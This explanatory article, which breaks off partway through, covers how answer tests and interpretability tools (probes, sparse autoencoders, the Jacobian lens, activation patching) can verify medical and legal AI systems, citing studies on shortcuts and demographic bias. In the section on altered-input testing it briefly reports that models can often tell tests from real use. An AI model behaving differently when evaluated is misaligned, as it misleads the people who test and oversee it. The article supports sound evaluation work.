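# Using interpretability to verify medical and legal AI systems before they are used

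## What tests of a system's answers can show before it is used

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a model gets from an input to an output, by reading and sometimes altering the numbers the model computes on the way. It has practical appeal in medicine and law because the systems available there are mostly neural networks, and nobody writes the rules a neural network uses to rank a symptom or weigh a contract clause. Training produces those rules by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs match a set of examples. A hospital checking such a system before use can't read the rules in the program, as an auditor might with ordinary software. It can test the system's answers, try to examine its internal computations, or do both.

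Verifying a system means checking, against stated criteria, that it does what its intended use requires. Testing the system's answers is the older method, takes fewer resources, and is enough for many purposes. How much interpretability can add depends on what these tests do not show.

### Two systems and some vocabulary

One imaginary system, a triage assistant, sorts patients' messages to a clinic by urgency, so that a nurse sees a message about chest pain before a request for a repeat prescription. Its mistakes tend to surface within days. Another, a trade-secret assistant, reads the papers in a dispute and assesses whether one company wrongfully took another's confidential information. That depends roughly on whether the information had value because it was secret, whether its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and whether the other side obtained or used it improperly. This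 assistant's mistakes may never surface, since often no later event proves a legal assessment wrong.

Both systems would probably run on a language model, which turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it, and the model's answer comes from the last layer. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of text or image. To test the triage assistant by its answers, a tester feeds it messages and compares the urgency levels it assigns with those a panel of nurses chose. This requires no access to the layers, so it works even on a product whose vendor keeps everything else secret. Interpretability work studies the activations, which usually requires the vendor's cooperation or a model whose weights anyone can download.

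A few standard measures describe how well the assistant's answers match the correct ones. Suppose the test contains 1,000 messages, 50 of them urgent. If the assistant flags 45 of the 50, its sensitivity, the share of urgent messages it flags, is 90%. If it leaves 855 of the other 950 unflagged, its specificity, the share of non-urgent messages it leaves unflagged, is also 90%. Even so, 95 of its 140 flags are false alarms. The clinic can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the assistant flags a message, but the assistant will then miss more emergencies. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the assistant's scores rank urgent messages above non-urgent ones, whatever cut-off the clinic picks. It is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent message scores higher than a randomly chosen non-urgent one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

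All of these numbers measure how well the assistant's answers match the truth on the test cases, but they don't show how it arrived at its scores.

### What a clean record is worth

The errors that matter most are rare, so a test of ordinary size may well reveal none. If no serious error occurs in n independent test cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious error is about 3/n. To derive this, let p be the true rate, so that the chance of seeing no serious errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.05. Solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

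Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

In October 2026 a Utah company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the system then selects from preapproved treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot is limited to adults and topical drugs and does not cover severe acne. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, of up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews the cases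 afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample. The company says that moving to the next stage requires written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

Suppose the pilot finds no serious errors, the best result it could produce. The upper bound on the rate of serious error would then be about 3% after 100 cases and about 0.6% after 500. The table adds two larger samples and shows the chance that a system that errs once in 1,000 cases would make no errors in each.

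| Cases, none with a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs. The largest test suite it reviews has 2,100 cases. Ruling out a harmful-output rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a harmful output, more than any of those suites contains. Whether an error rate of 0.6% is good enough depends on the error. It might be acceptable if the error is suggesting an unsuitable acne cream, but a triage assistant that handled 200 messages a day and made serious errors at that rate would average more than one a day.

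The bound also has conditions, and a pilot like Utah's may not fully meet several of them. Physicians check the system's prescriptions in the first 100 cases before they reach patients, so an absence of harm is evidence about the system and the physicians together. Bounding the system's own error rate requires counting the prescriptions the physicians rejected. The bound also depends on how thoroughly people look for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who meet a claim of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. In the pilot's last stage, according to ABC News, physicians review 10% of prescriptions each month plus any case with an escalation or a side effect, so a poorly chosen drug that merely fails to work could easily go unreviewed.

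Each subgroup's error rate has to be bounded separately, using the number of cases from that subgroup. If 40 of 500 patients had very dark skin and the system made no errors on them, that would bound the error rate for such patients at 7.5%, whatever the overall figure. The bound also covers only the kinds of cases in the sample. A good record on mild acne is weak evidence about rosacea, and weaker still about moles, because a model's ability can be uneven across nearby tasks, as *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) stresses.

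Meeting the agreement target would also leave the true rate of agreement uncertain. If physicians agreed with 95 prescriptions out of 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the company already reports agreement above 96% in real-world cases. But a physician's agreement doesn't establish that a prescription is right, and a physician who sees the proposed prescription first may be inclined to approve it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants relief from certain rules but expressly withholds endorsement.

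More cases and better follow-up would fix most of these problems. A large sample from the population a system will serve, with careful tracking of what happened to people, is strong evidence about how often the system errs there. It's hard to see how interpretability could improve that estimate.

### Right answers on wrong grounds

A system's test score does not guarantee that it will be as accurate next year or at another hospital. The system can give the correct answer on wrong grounds, usually by relying on a shortcut, which is a cue that occurs with the correct answer in the test data but is not a valid reason for it.

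The best-known medical example dates from 2018, when John Zech and colleagues trained image-recognition networks, far simpler than current models, to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospitals. The likely reason was the mix of patients. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and networks could learn to tell the two sources apart with better than 99.9% accuracy. Ranking the images by source alone, without examining the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

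Three years later, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found the same problem in networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays, which used cues such as text markers at the edge of the film. They also found that some shortcuts keep working at a new hospital because its X-rays share the same quirks. Even a good score on outside data therefore doesn't establish that a network is detecting signs of disease.

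In law, the most direct evidence comes from *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines which phrases in a case description push a language model toward its judgment. It tests four small open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two legal models, SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. It uses 100 cases from each of five legal datasets.

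Two senior lawyers picked ten informative phrases from each case. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then voted on whether each phrase was relevant to the judgment, irrelevant, or forbidden, which mostly meant that it described what somebody else had done. The researchers masked the phrases in every possible combination, which made 1,024 versions of each case, and recorded the score the model gave to the judgment, such as "Assault", for each version.

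They then broke the scores down into contributions from sets of phrases. An AND contribution applies only when every phrase in its set is present, and an OR contribution applies when at least one is. For each of the 1,024 versions, the contributions that apply add up to the model's score, but only a small fraction of all contributions are large enough to matter. An AND contribution is considered reliable if its set includes a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. An OR contribution is considered partly reliable, in proportion to the share of relevant phrases in its set. The main measure is the total size of the reliable contributions divided by the total size of all the large ones, ignoring plus and minus signs.

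By this measure, over half of what drove the judgments was unreliable, in both the general and the legal models. In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing slight injury. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. SaulLM correctly answered "Assault" for Andy. Some of the phrases that raised the score were relevant: "slightly injured" added 0.47 and "bit" added 0.33. But "with a shovel", which describes what Bob did, added 0.93, and "death" lowered the score by 1.04. Only 41.5% of the total was reliable. BAI-Law also judged Andy correctly, with 44.5% reliable. In a plain fistfight, both models reached about 77%, with words such as "dissatisfaction" and "anger" accounting for part of the unreliable remainder.

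The perfect fit on 1,024 versions is weak evidence that the contributions correspond to something in the model, because a sum of enough AND terms can reproduce any table of 1,024 scores. It is better evidence that so few of the contributions are large. The measure also counts contributions that offset each other at full size. The shovel and the death nearly cancel, leaving a net effect of about −0.1, and Chen and colleagues report that in most of their tests well over 60% of all effects cancelled in this way. These effects could still matter in a case with the shovel but without the death, where a push of 0.93 from another man's weapon might have nothing to offset it. The "over half" finding comes from four small models tested on short and deliberately simple cases, and it should not be applied to a much larger model without measuring again.

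### Why the grounds matter if the answer is right

Shortcuts that work on test records can stop working when conditions change. Suppose that in a clinic's old records most messages sent after midnight were urgent, because people with minor complaints waited and phoned in the morning. A triage assistant could score well on those records by relying on the time stamp. Then the clinic launches an app, and patients start requesting repeat prescriptions at one in the morning. The assistant wrongly marks many of these requests as urgent, and it gives low priority to a stroke that someone describes calmly at eleven in the morning. The 3/n bound on the error rate was correct for the old messages, but it doesn't apply to the new ones.

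A system that relies on shortcuts can also score well on average while treating some groups worse. For example, an assistant might take fluent, medically worded English as a sign of seriousness. People who write differently would then wait longer in an emergency, but if only a few of the test messages came from them, the overall sensitivity would barely change. Demographic details in a record can also affect clinical answers. In the legal study, Chen and colleagues changed only the victim's occupation in a robbery case, from judge to volunteer, and SaulLM's output changed from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned". The output stayed at "Robbery" when the victim was a lawyer or a policeman, but changed again when the victim was a programmer.

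The remaining argument is that the losing side has a claim to reasons it can answer, even if the system is never wrong. Suppose the trade-secret assistant favours whichever side's papers come from a large law firm, because large firms won more of the cases in its training data, but reaches the right result in a particular dispute. If the company had lost because it failed to protect its files, it could contest that finding by producing its password policy and confidentiality agreements. It has no way to contest a decision based on the other side's law firm, and probably no way to learn that the firm counted.

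That last argument has much more force in law than in medicine. A patient whose stroke got prompt attention has little to complain of, even if the triage assistant moved her message up the queue for a bad reason. In triage, bad grounds matter mainly because they suggest that the assistant will give bad answers in other cases. Someone who sees legal assessments the same way, as predictions to score against outcomes, will find the first two arguments sufficient and the third overly fussy, but someone who believes people are owed a reason for legal decisions about them will disagree.

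### When better tests would be enough

A shortcut that matters must change an answer at some point, and a good enough test will catch it when it does. Testers can try the system at more hospitals, or alter the suspicious detail in real cases and see whether the output changes. They don't need to look at the system's activations to do either.

Much of the evidence above supports the reply. Testing on data from a third hospital system exposed the pneumonia network's flaw. Swapping one word exposed the occupation bias, and anyone who could enter a case into SaulLM could have run that test. The phrase analysis was worse at flagging this bias. The reliable share was above 80% with either occupation, well above the share in the assault case, yet the verdict flipped when the occupation changed. The phrase analysis is also a large, systematic test with altered inputs, since it masks phrases in the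 input and uses only the resulting output scores, without examining the layers between.

Altered cases can also produce numbers that a regulator could use. If a tester swaps the victim's occupation in 300 independent robbery cases and no verdict changes, then by the same 3/n rule the swap changes at most about 1% of verdicts in cases of that kind. Where the vendor exposes the scores, checking them as well as the verdicts helps. In the robbery case, the phrase "a judge" alone added 0.19 to the score, and a tester who saw only the verdicts would miss that effect unless the verdict was close.

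Testers can check whether a system relies on a cue by changing the cue and comparing the answers, provided they can name the cue, change it without changing the correct answer, and cover the conditions in which people will use the system. The system must also behave in the test as it will in use. This is no longer a safe assumption because, as Konrad and colleagues point out, models can often distinguish tests from use. A person's occupation in a robbery case easily meets the first two requirements, but many cues don't. A tester can paint over a text marker on an X-ray, but differences in scanner and image processing affect the whole image. If testers suspect that an assistant favours big companies in trade-secret disputes, they can change the company's size, but this also changes what steps the company could reasonably be expected to take to protect its secrets. The correct answer may therefore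 change too, which makes a changed output weak evidence of favouritism.

The number of possible combinations is also an obstacle. Ten phrases make 1,024 combinations, twenty make about a million, and forty make about a trillion. A real medical record or case file has far more than forty details. Chen and colleagues suggest treating whole sentences or paragraphs as single units, which reduces the count but can't isolate a cue inside a paragraph. Testers who already suspect the right combination don't need to try them all, but someone has to suspect it first. In the legal study, people formed those suspicions by going through short, simple cases phrase by phrase. The midnight time stamp is the sort of detail nobody thinks to vary until after it has caused an error. If a researcher could read from the triage assistant's activations that it responds strongly to the hour, the clinic would know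 which detail to alter, and an ordinary answer test could check whether the hour changes its answers.

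## Finding medical and legal concepts inside a model

To learn whether the triage assistant responds to the hour a message arrived, a researcher first has to find the hour in its activations. A concept is readable from activations if a simple rule, using only the activations, can separate texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, including texts not used to make the rule. The hour is almost certainly readable, because it is part of the input and the layers carry forward much of what they receive.

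A model uses a concept if changing the internal state that carries it would change the output. A concept can be readable without being used. The assistant might carry the hour through every layer only because it prints the time of arrival at the top of its report, but assign the same urgency at noon and at midnight. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, warns against inferring that a model uses a concept because the concept can be read. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) test separately whether a concept can be read and whether it is used. Researchers usually read a concept first, because it's hard to alter the state that carries it before locating that state.

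### Probes

The simplest reading tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one concept from activations. Say that a layer of the triage assistant computes 4,000 numbers for each message, and call that list h. The probe gives each number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

To train the probe, a researcher runs a few thousand old messages through the assistant and marks which ones arrived after midnight. The researcher then adjusts w and b, without changing the assistant, until those messages score high and the others score low. Finally, the researcher scores new messages and reports the AUC. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier could compute the concept from raw information in h, so its success would reveal little about what the model had computed.

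A simple probe can also miss a concept that is there. In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) gave five open models with 27 to 120 billion parameters prompts about people aged 1 to 100. At one layer of Llama3.3-70B, a straight-line fit for age broke between 17 and 18, probably because the model separates minors from adults. A clinic that ran a linear probe at that layer might conclude that the model represents age poorly, when it represents age well but not along a straight line. Most of the five models had some layer where age ran close to a straight line, so a failed probe at one layer is a reason to try others before drawing a conclusion.

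The more serious limitation is that a probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. It could confirm a suspicion about the midnight time stamp, but somebody would need to have that suspicion first.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without anyone naming them in advance. It deals with an awkward fact about neural networks, which is that a single number in h usually contributes to many concepts, while a single concept spreads across many numbers. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, explain the method for a medical readership. The autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations from one layer of the model under study:

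1. It encodes h into a much longer list, z, which has one number for each feature in a large dictionary. Most of these numbers should be zero or close to it.
2. It rebuilds the activation from z. Each feature has a direction, and the network adds up the directions in the amounts that z gives, which produces an approximation of h called ĥ.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the following loss as small as possible:

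L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between h and ĥ. The second term is ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in z, multiplied by a weight α. For example, one encoding of an activation might have an error of 0.2 and a ‖z‖₁ of 4, while another has an error of 0.5 and a ‖z‖₁ of 3. If α is 0.1, their losses are 0.6 and 0.8, so training favours the more accurate encoding. If α is 0.5, their losses are 2.2 and 2.0, so training favours the sparser one. Some designs drop the penalty and instead keep only the k largest numbers in z, setting the rest to zero.

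This loss does not refer to medicine or law. A feature gets its name afterwards, when a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most and proposes a description. The name can easily overstate what the feature represents. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains autoencoders on medical text, lists a "Lapse Feature" that responds to both prolapse of a heart valve and prolapse of the uterus. The feature scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automated check of its description, but the two conditions have little in common clinically, and the feature may track a fragment of a word.

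Metzger and colleagues illustrate the medical use with an imagined patient whose heart failure has suddenly worsened. A model gives that diagnosis, and the autoencoder shows active features for fluid in the lung tissue, an enlarged heart on the X-ray, congestive heart failure and the blood thinner Xarelto. These features fit the diagnosis but don't confirm it. They would support it more strongly if features for raised NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, and for weak pumping on ultrasound were also active.

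The features describe the model's internal state, not the patient. If somebody pasted another patient's blood result into the chart, the NT-proBNP feature would be just as active. Metzger and colleagues call sparse autoencoders "auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools". Features can help explain an output or point to a possible fault, but they can't establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. Their article is a viewpoint and reports no new data. It estimates that training an autoencoder typically costs $1,000 to $4,000 in rented computing, not counting the time physicians spend naming features. Each layer needs its own autoencoder.

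In one kind of system, reading a feature does show how the system uses it. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) presents a medical search tool that ranks documents by comparing the z of the query with the z of each document, so every feature's contribution to the ranking is known exactly. When someone asked what laboratory monitoring newborns on oral retinoids need, the features for laboratory work, retinoids and surveillance raised the score of a passage that mentioned all three but didn't answer the question, while the passage with the answer came 23rd. The ranking can be explained this way because it is computed from the features. In an ordinary language model, the autoencoder is separate from the model, and the model's answer doesn't pass through it.

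### Twenty-six trade-secret factors

The most direct legal evidence that concepts can be read inside a model comes from trade-secret law. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) starts from CATO, a catalogue of 26 recurring fact patterns, or factors, that legal experts distilled from trade-secret cases. Each factor favours one side. The plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement or bribed an employee, and weaker if the plaintiff took no security measures or disclosed the information in public. The trade-secret assistant would need to recognise most of these factors to do its job.

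Real cases mix several factors, so Zhang and Ashley had a language model write passages of two to four sentences, each built around a single factor. A second model checked every passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. They kept a passage only if the checks confirmed its intended factor and found no others except those that follow logically from it. This left 6,992 passages with a factor, 217 to 324 per factor, and 901 with none.

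In a human audit of 220 randomly chosen passages, with the models' labels hidden, the human and machine labels agreed on 217, or 98.6%. This is good evidence for the labels as a whole, since it puts the overall disagreement rate below about 4%. It is much weaker evidence for any one factor, because the audit covered only eight passages per factor. A factor with no disagreements in its eight passages could still have a disagreement rate of up to about 31%.

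Zhang and Ashley then ran the passages through three small open-weight models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B (the "B" stands for billions of parameters). They read the activations about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers and averaged them over each passage. They used roughly half the passages for training and the rest for testing. Probes on the full activations reached AUCs of 0.998 to 1.000 at the best layer for every factor in every model.

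Zhang and Ashley next tested how much of this a few features could recover. For each factor, they ranked the features of publicly available autoencoders by how well each one separated training passages with the factor from those without it. They then tested the best one, or the best five, on the remaining passages. The table gives the average AUC over all 26 factors at the middle layer.

| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
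|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

At each factor's best layer, the single-feature AUCs ranged from 0.86 to 1.00. The lowest was for a factor about using materials under confidentiality restrictions, where using five features raised the AUC from 0.861 to 0.970 in the smallest model. Choosing the best layer on the same test passages inflates these figures only slightly, since the next-best layer's AUC was typically about 0.011 lower.

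The features chosen for a factor may depend on which passages are sampled. To check this, Zhang and Ashley redrew the training passages for Qwen3-8B three times and chose five features per factor afresh each time. They measured overlap as the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either, so two sets of five score 0.67 if they share four features and 0.43 if they share three. The average overlap met their preset threshold of 0.6 for 22 of the 26 factors. Over ten further redraws, the features chosen for each of the other four factors came from a pool of only eight or nine, and their classifiers still predicted well. So the choice of features doesn't depend much on which passages are sampled. The check covered one model and one set of autoencoders, and every redraw came from the same machine-written collection.

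### "Could be" and "was" reverse-engineered

Two of the factors concern reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. One applies when the information *could be* learned this way, and the other when the defendant actually learned it this way. Both favour the defendant. If any buyer could take a lock apart and see how it works, the mechanism was hardly secret, and a defendant that did take it apart probably obtained the information properly. But suppose the defendant could have dismantled the lock and instead paid an employee for the drawings. An assistant that confuses the two factors would wrongly treat that defendant as having reverse engineered the lock.

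In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single indicator of both factors, with AUCs of about 0.95. It seems to respond to reverse engineering as a topic, whether or not anyone did it. The two larger models look more promising because each factor has its own best feature, but the scores don't show that these features distinguish one factor from the other.

The choice of negatives explains this. Anything that somebody did reverse-engineer could be reverse-engineered, so "was" passages also express "could be", and Zhang and Ashley rightly left them out of the negatives for "could be". "Could be" passages do count as negatives for "was", but they make up only 3 or 4% of those negatives. A feature that ranked the "was" passages above everything unrelated, but separated them from the "could be" passages no better than chance, would still have an AUC of about 0.98.

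By the same arithmetic, a probe on the full activations with an overall AUC of at least 0.998 must rank "was" above "could be" in roughly nine or more comparisons out of ten, even if all its errors are in these comparisons. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the factors, whether or not any single feature does. A direct test of the features would compare how strongly they activate on pairs of passages that differ only in whether the defendant did the work.

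### What the high scores leave open

Zhang and Ashley also trained a classifier without using a language model. It used only the words and pairs of adjacent words in each passage, giving more weight to those that are rare elsewhere, and its AUC was nearly perfect too. The high scores therefore aren't evidence of a legal concept distinct from the wording. Several of the published examples of missing security measures contain the phrase "shared drive with no access controls", and a probe could succeed by detecting a trace of that phrase. The models may well represent something more abstract, but this can't be shown with passages whose wording is enough to identify the factor. Zhang and Ashley suggest changing the legal facts while keeping the wording similar, for example by having somebody other than the plaintiff take the security measures. If a probe still gave a positive result for the factor,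 it would be making the same mistake as SaulLM, which counted Bob's shovel against Andy.

The passages were also short and synthetic, so the scores don't carry over to real case files. In a real file, several factors occur together, the parties dispute the facts, and evidence for one factor may be scattered over many documents. Length alone could make the method fail, because it averages activations over the whole text. A sentence about passwords might account for a third of the average in a three-sentence passage, but less than 0.1 per cent in a file of 30,000 tokens (the words and word pieces that a model processes). Scoring each sentence separately could avoid this, but someone would then have to decide how to combine thousands of scores, many of them false alarms. The training and test passages also came from the same generator, so even the new passages used for testing resembled the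 training prose.

Zhang and Ashley also didn't suppress or amplify any feature, or ask the models for a legal assessment that such a change might have affected. The results therefore can't show that any model relies on these features when it judges a dispute. They do provide a useful start for testing this by intervention, with 78 specific candidates, one for each factor in each model.

### Reading intermediate concepts as words

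Probes need labelled examples, and autoencoder features need names. A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, gives its results directly as words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The lens relies on the fact that a language model already has a way of turning activations into words. At the last layer, a matrix, W, converts the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An activation from a middle layer isn't yet in the right form for this, so the lens first translates it. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change at a given layer alters the last layer's activations, at the same position in the text and at later ones. Such a table of effects is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J,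 for each layer. The reading is then

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activation tends, on average, to make the model produce now or later.

The list can contain steps that appear in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. They also tested whether the concepts shown by the lens affect the output. When asked to think of a sport and name it, the model chose soccer. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it named rugby. In a triage assistant, the lens might show "heart" while the model processes a message about a heavy arm and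 sweating, even if the answer gives only an urgency level.

If "race" or "insurance" is missing from the lens's list, an auditor can't conclude that a medical model ignored it. The part of an activation that the lens captures well accounts for at most 10% of its total variation, and a model can act on information in the rest. When Claude was given a passage set in the past, it continued in the past tense, but "past" appeared among the lens's top words only when the question was explicitly about when the events took place.

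The basic lens also works one token at a time, which is a problem in fields with many multi-token terms, such as "heart failure" and "reverse engineering". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem. The basic lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The method may also suit some models better than others. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong forum post, reports a small replication on GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. In that replication, the lens did worse than the logit lens, a simpler method that skips the translation step.

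Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates* in October. The original gives every position in the text equal weight, and some positions add a lot of noise to the average. The new version sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding the clusters that produce poor readings. It also adopts a change from *R-lens* that limits the errors that build up when researchers trace effects back through many layers. With that change, the lens produced "Japan" at layer 2 instead of layer 14 for a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated. The J++ lens also filters out words that look spurious, which makes the lists cleaner, but an auditor looking for an unsuspected cue would want to know which words the filter removes.

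Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the J++ lens identified intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor in their tests. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings a colleague might share at a lab meeting. A hospital or law firm would still need to test the lens on its own kind of documents.

### When experts name a feature differently

The lens produces words directly, but people have to name autoencoder features or check their names, and experts don't always agree. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin". One physician might name it "myocardial infarction" (a heart attack) and another "unstable angina". The difference matters because a raised level of troponin, which damaged heart muscle releases, distinguishes a heart attack from unstable angina.

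A researcher could test this disagreement by giving the model pairs of notes that are identical except that one reports a raised troponin level and the other a normal one. If the feature responds mainly to the raised level, "myocardial infarction" is the better name. If it responds equally to both, neither physician is right, and a name like "tests for a suspected heart attack" would be more accurate.

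Asking experts whether a label seems reasonable is a weaker check. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, had four clinicians rate 30 feature labels from networks that predict outcomes such as death from intensive-care measurements. These networks were not language models, although a language model wrote the labels. The clinicians' average ratings were high, between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5, but a high average can hide a dispute about the label that matters in a given case. The clinicians disputed one that read "Cardiogenic Shock", and their agreement on individual labels was weak, with kappa ranging from 0.11 to 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their agreement may look weak partly because kappa gives little credit for agreement when nearly everyone answers 4 or 5.

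Bouchacourt and Brison gave five medical experts the name of a feature and a text, and asked whether the text would activate the feature. The experts were right in 27 of 30 cases. Being able to predict a feature's behaviour from its name is better evidence for the name than its sounding right. But the features came from among those with the best-scoring descriptions, so the result shows only that some names are good.

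Zhang and Ashley avoid part of the problem by starting with a concept that experts have already defined and then looking for a feature that matches it. But lawyers can still disagree about the concept itself. Two lawyers might predict perfectly which passages activate the "security measures" feature and still disagree about whether a single password shared by the whole office is a security measure. More work on the activations won't settle that disagreement. For persistent disagreements among physicians, Metzger and colleagues recommend having reviewers record their reasons, keeping all of their labels instead of only the majority's, and asking a senior expert to decide only when a case stays ambiguous.

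## Tracing which internal steps led to an answer

A probe can show that the triage assistant represents the hour of a message, but not whether the hour affects its answer. Testing for that effect requires an intervention, which means changing an internal state and observing how the output changes. If the answer changes in the predicted way, the model causally uses the concept.

The prediction matters because almost any large disturbance inside a network changes its output. Suppose a researcher replaces the assistant's internal state for "one in the morning" with its state for "one in the afternoon". If the assistant starts producing gibberish, the swap has only disrupted the network. If the urgency level drops and the rest of the report stays the same, the assistant probably used the hour to set the urgency level.

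### Activation patching

The replacement in that example is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual experiment, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a source text, such as a message sent at 1 a.m., and save the activations.
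2. Run it on a target text, the same message sent at 1 p.m., and record the answer.
3. Run it on the target text again, but at one layer ℓ and one position i in the text, insert the saved activation:

h_target(ℓ, i) ← h_source(ℓ, i)

If the answer moves towards the one from the source run, that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two messages. If the answer stays put, the information that matters is somewhere else, or in several places at once, so researchers repeat the third run across many layers and positions. One way to score each attempt is

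rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the source answer before the patch and p* is its probability afterwards. If the patch raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is 0.5. The choice of score can affect the conclusion, as can the way the two texts differ, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used patching to find where in OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, a patient's gender and race affect its answers. They first asked the model to invent patients with a given disease. It made 98% of its sarcoidosis patients and 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients female, while the real US figures are about 64% and 76%. They then saved the activation for the word "Male" in the sentence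 "The patient is Male" and inserted it at the last token of the disease's name.

The effect was concentrated around layer 18. Inserting the activation at its normal size didn't change the patients' gender, but doubling it made every patient male, with little change to the rest of the description. An activation taken from the words "prostate cancer" also worked, and in sentences about nurses and secretaries it changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 cases.

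Information about race was more spread out. Patching had an effect at layer 4 and again at layers 18 to 20, and it worked better on several neighbouring layers together than on one. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) also found race and ethnicity cues spread over many units in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Ahsan and colleagues next tested whether these states affect clinical answers. They took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often after a "Female" patch than after a "Male" one, and 8.25 points more often after a "Black" patch than after a "White" one. The results varied a good deal among the four wordings of the question, with spreads of 2.2 and 5.8 points. In two further tests, each on a single case,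 the patches moved the correct diagnosis up or down the model's ranked list by an average of 0.24 places for gender and 0.08 for race.

Since the notes were the same in each comparison, the patched state must have caused the difference. The size of the effect in ordinary use is less clear, because the researchers doubled the activations. When they wrote the patient's race in the prompt instead, the gap was 4.3 points, about half as large. That test also found the direction of both biases without access to the model's layers. Patching also showed where in the model the effect arose, and it let the researchers set a patient's race without naming it.

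An intervention can show that a model uses a particular fact, such as the patient's gender, but people still have to decide whether it should. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so one clinician might accept gender as weak evidence of risk. Another might object that the question was about what this patient's notes showed.

### Steering

Patching copies everything in the saved activation, including whatever else the source text happened to put there. Steering is more selective. It adds one chosen direction to the activation:

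h′ = h + α · v

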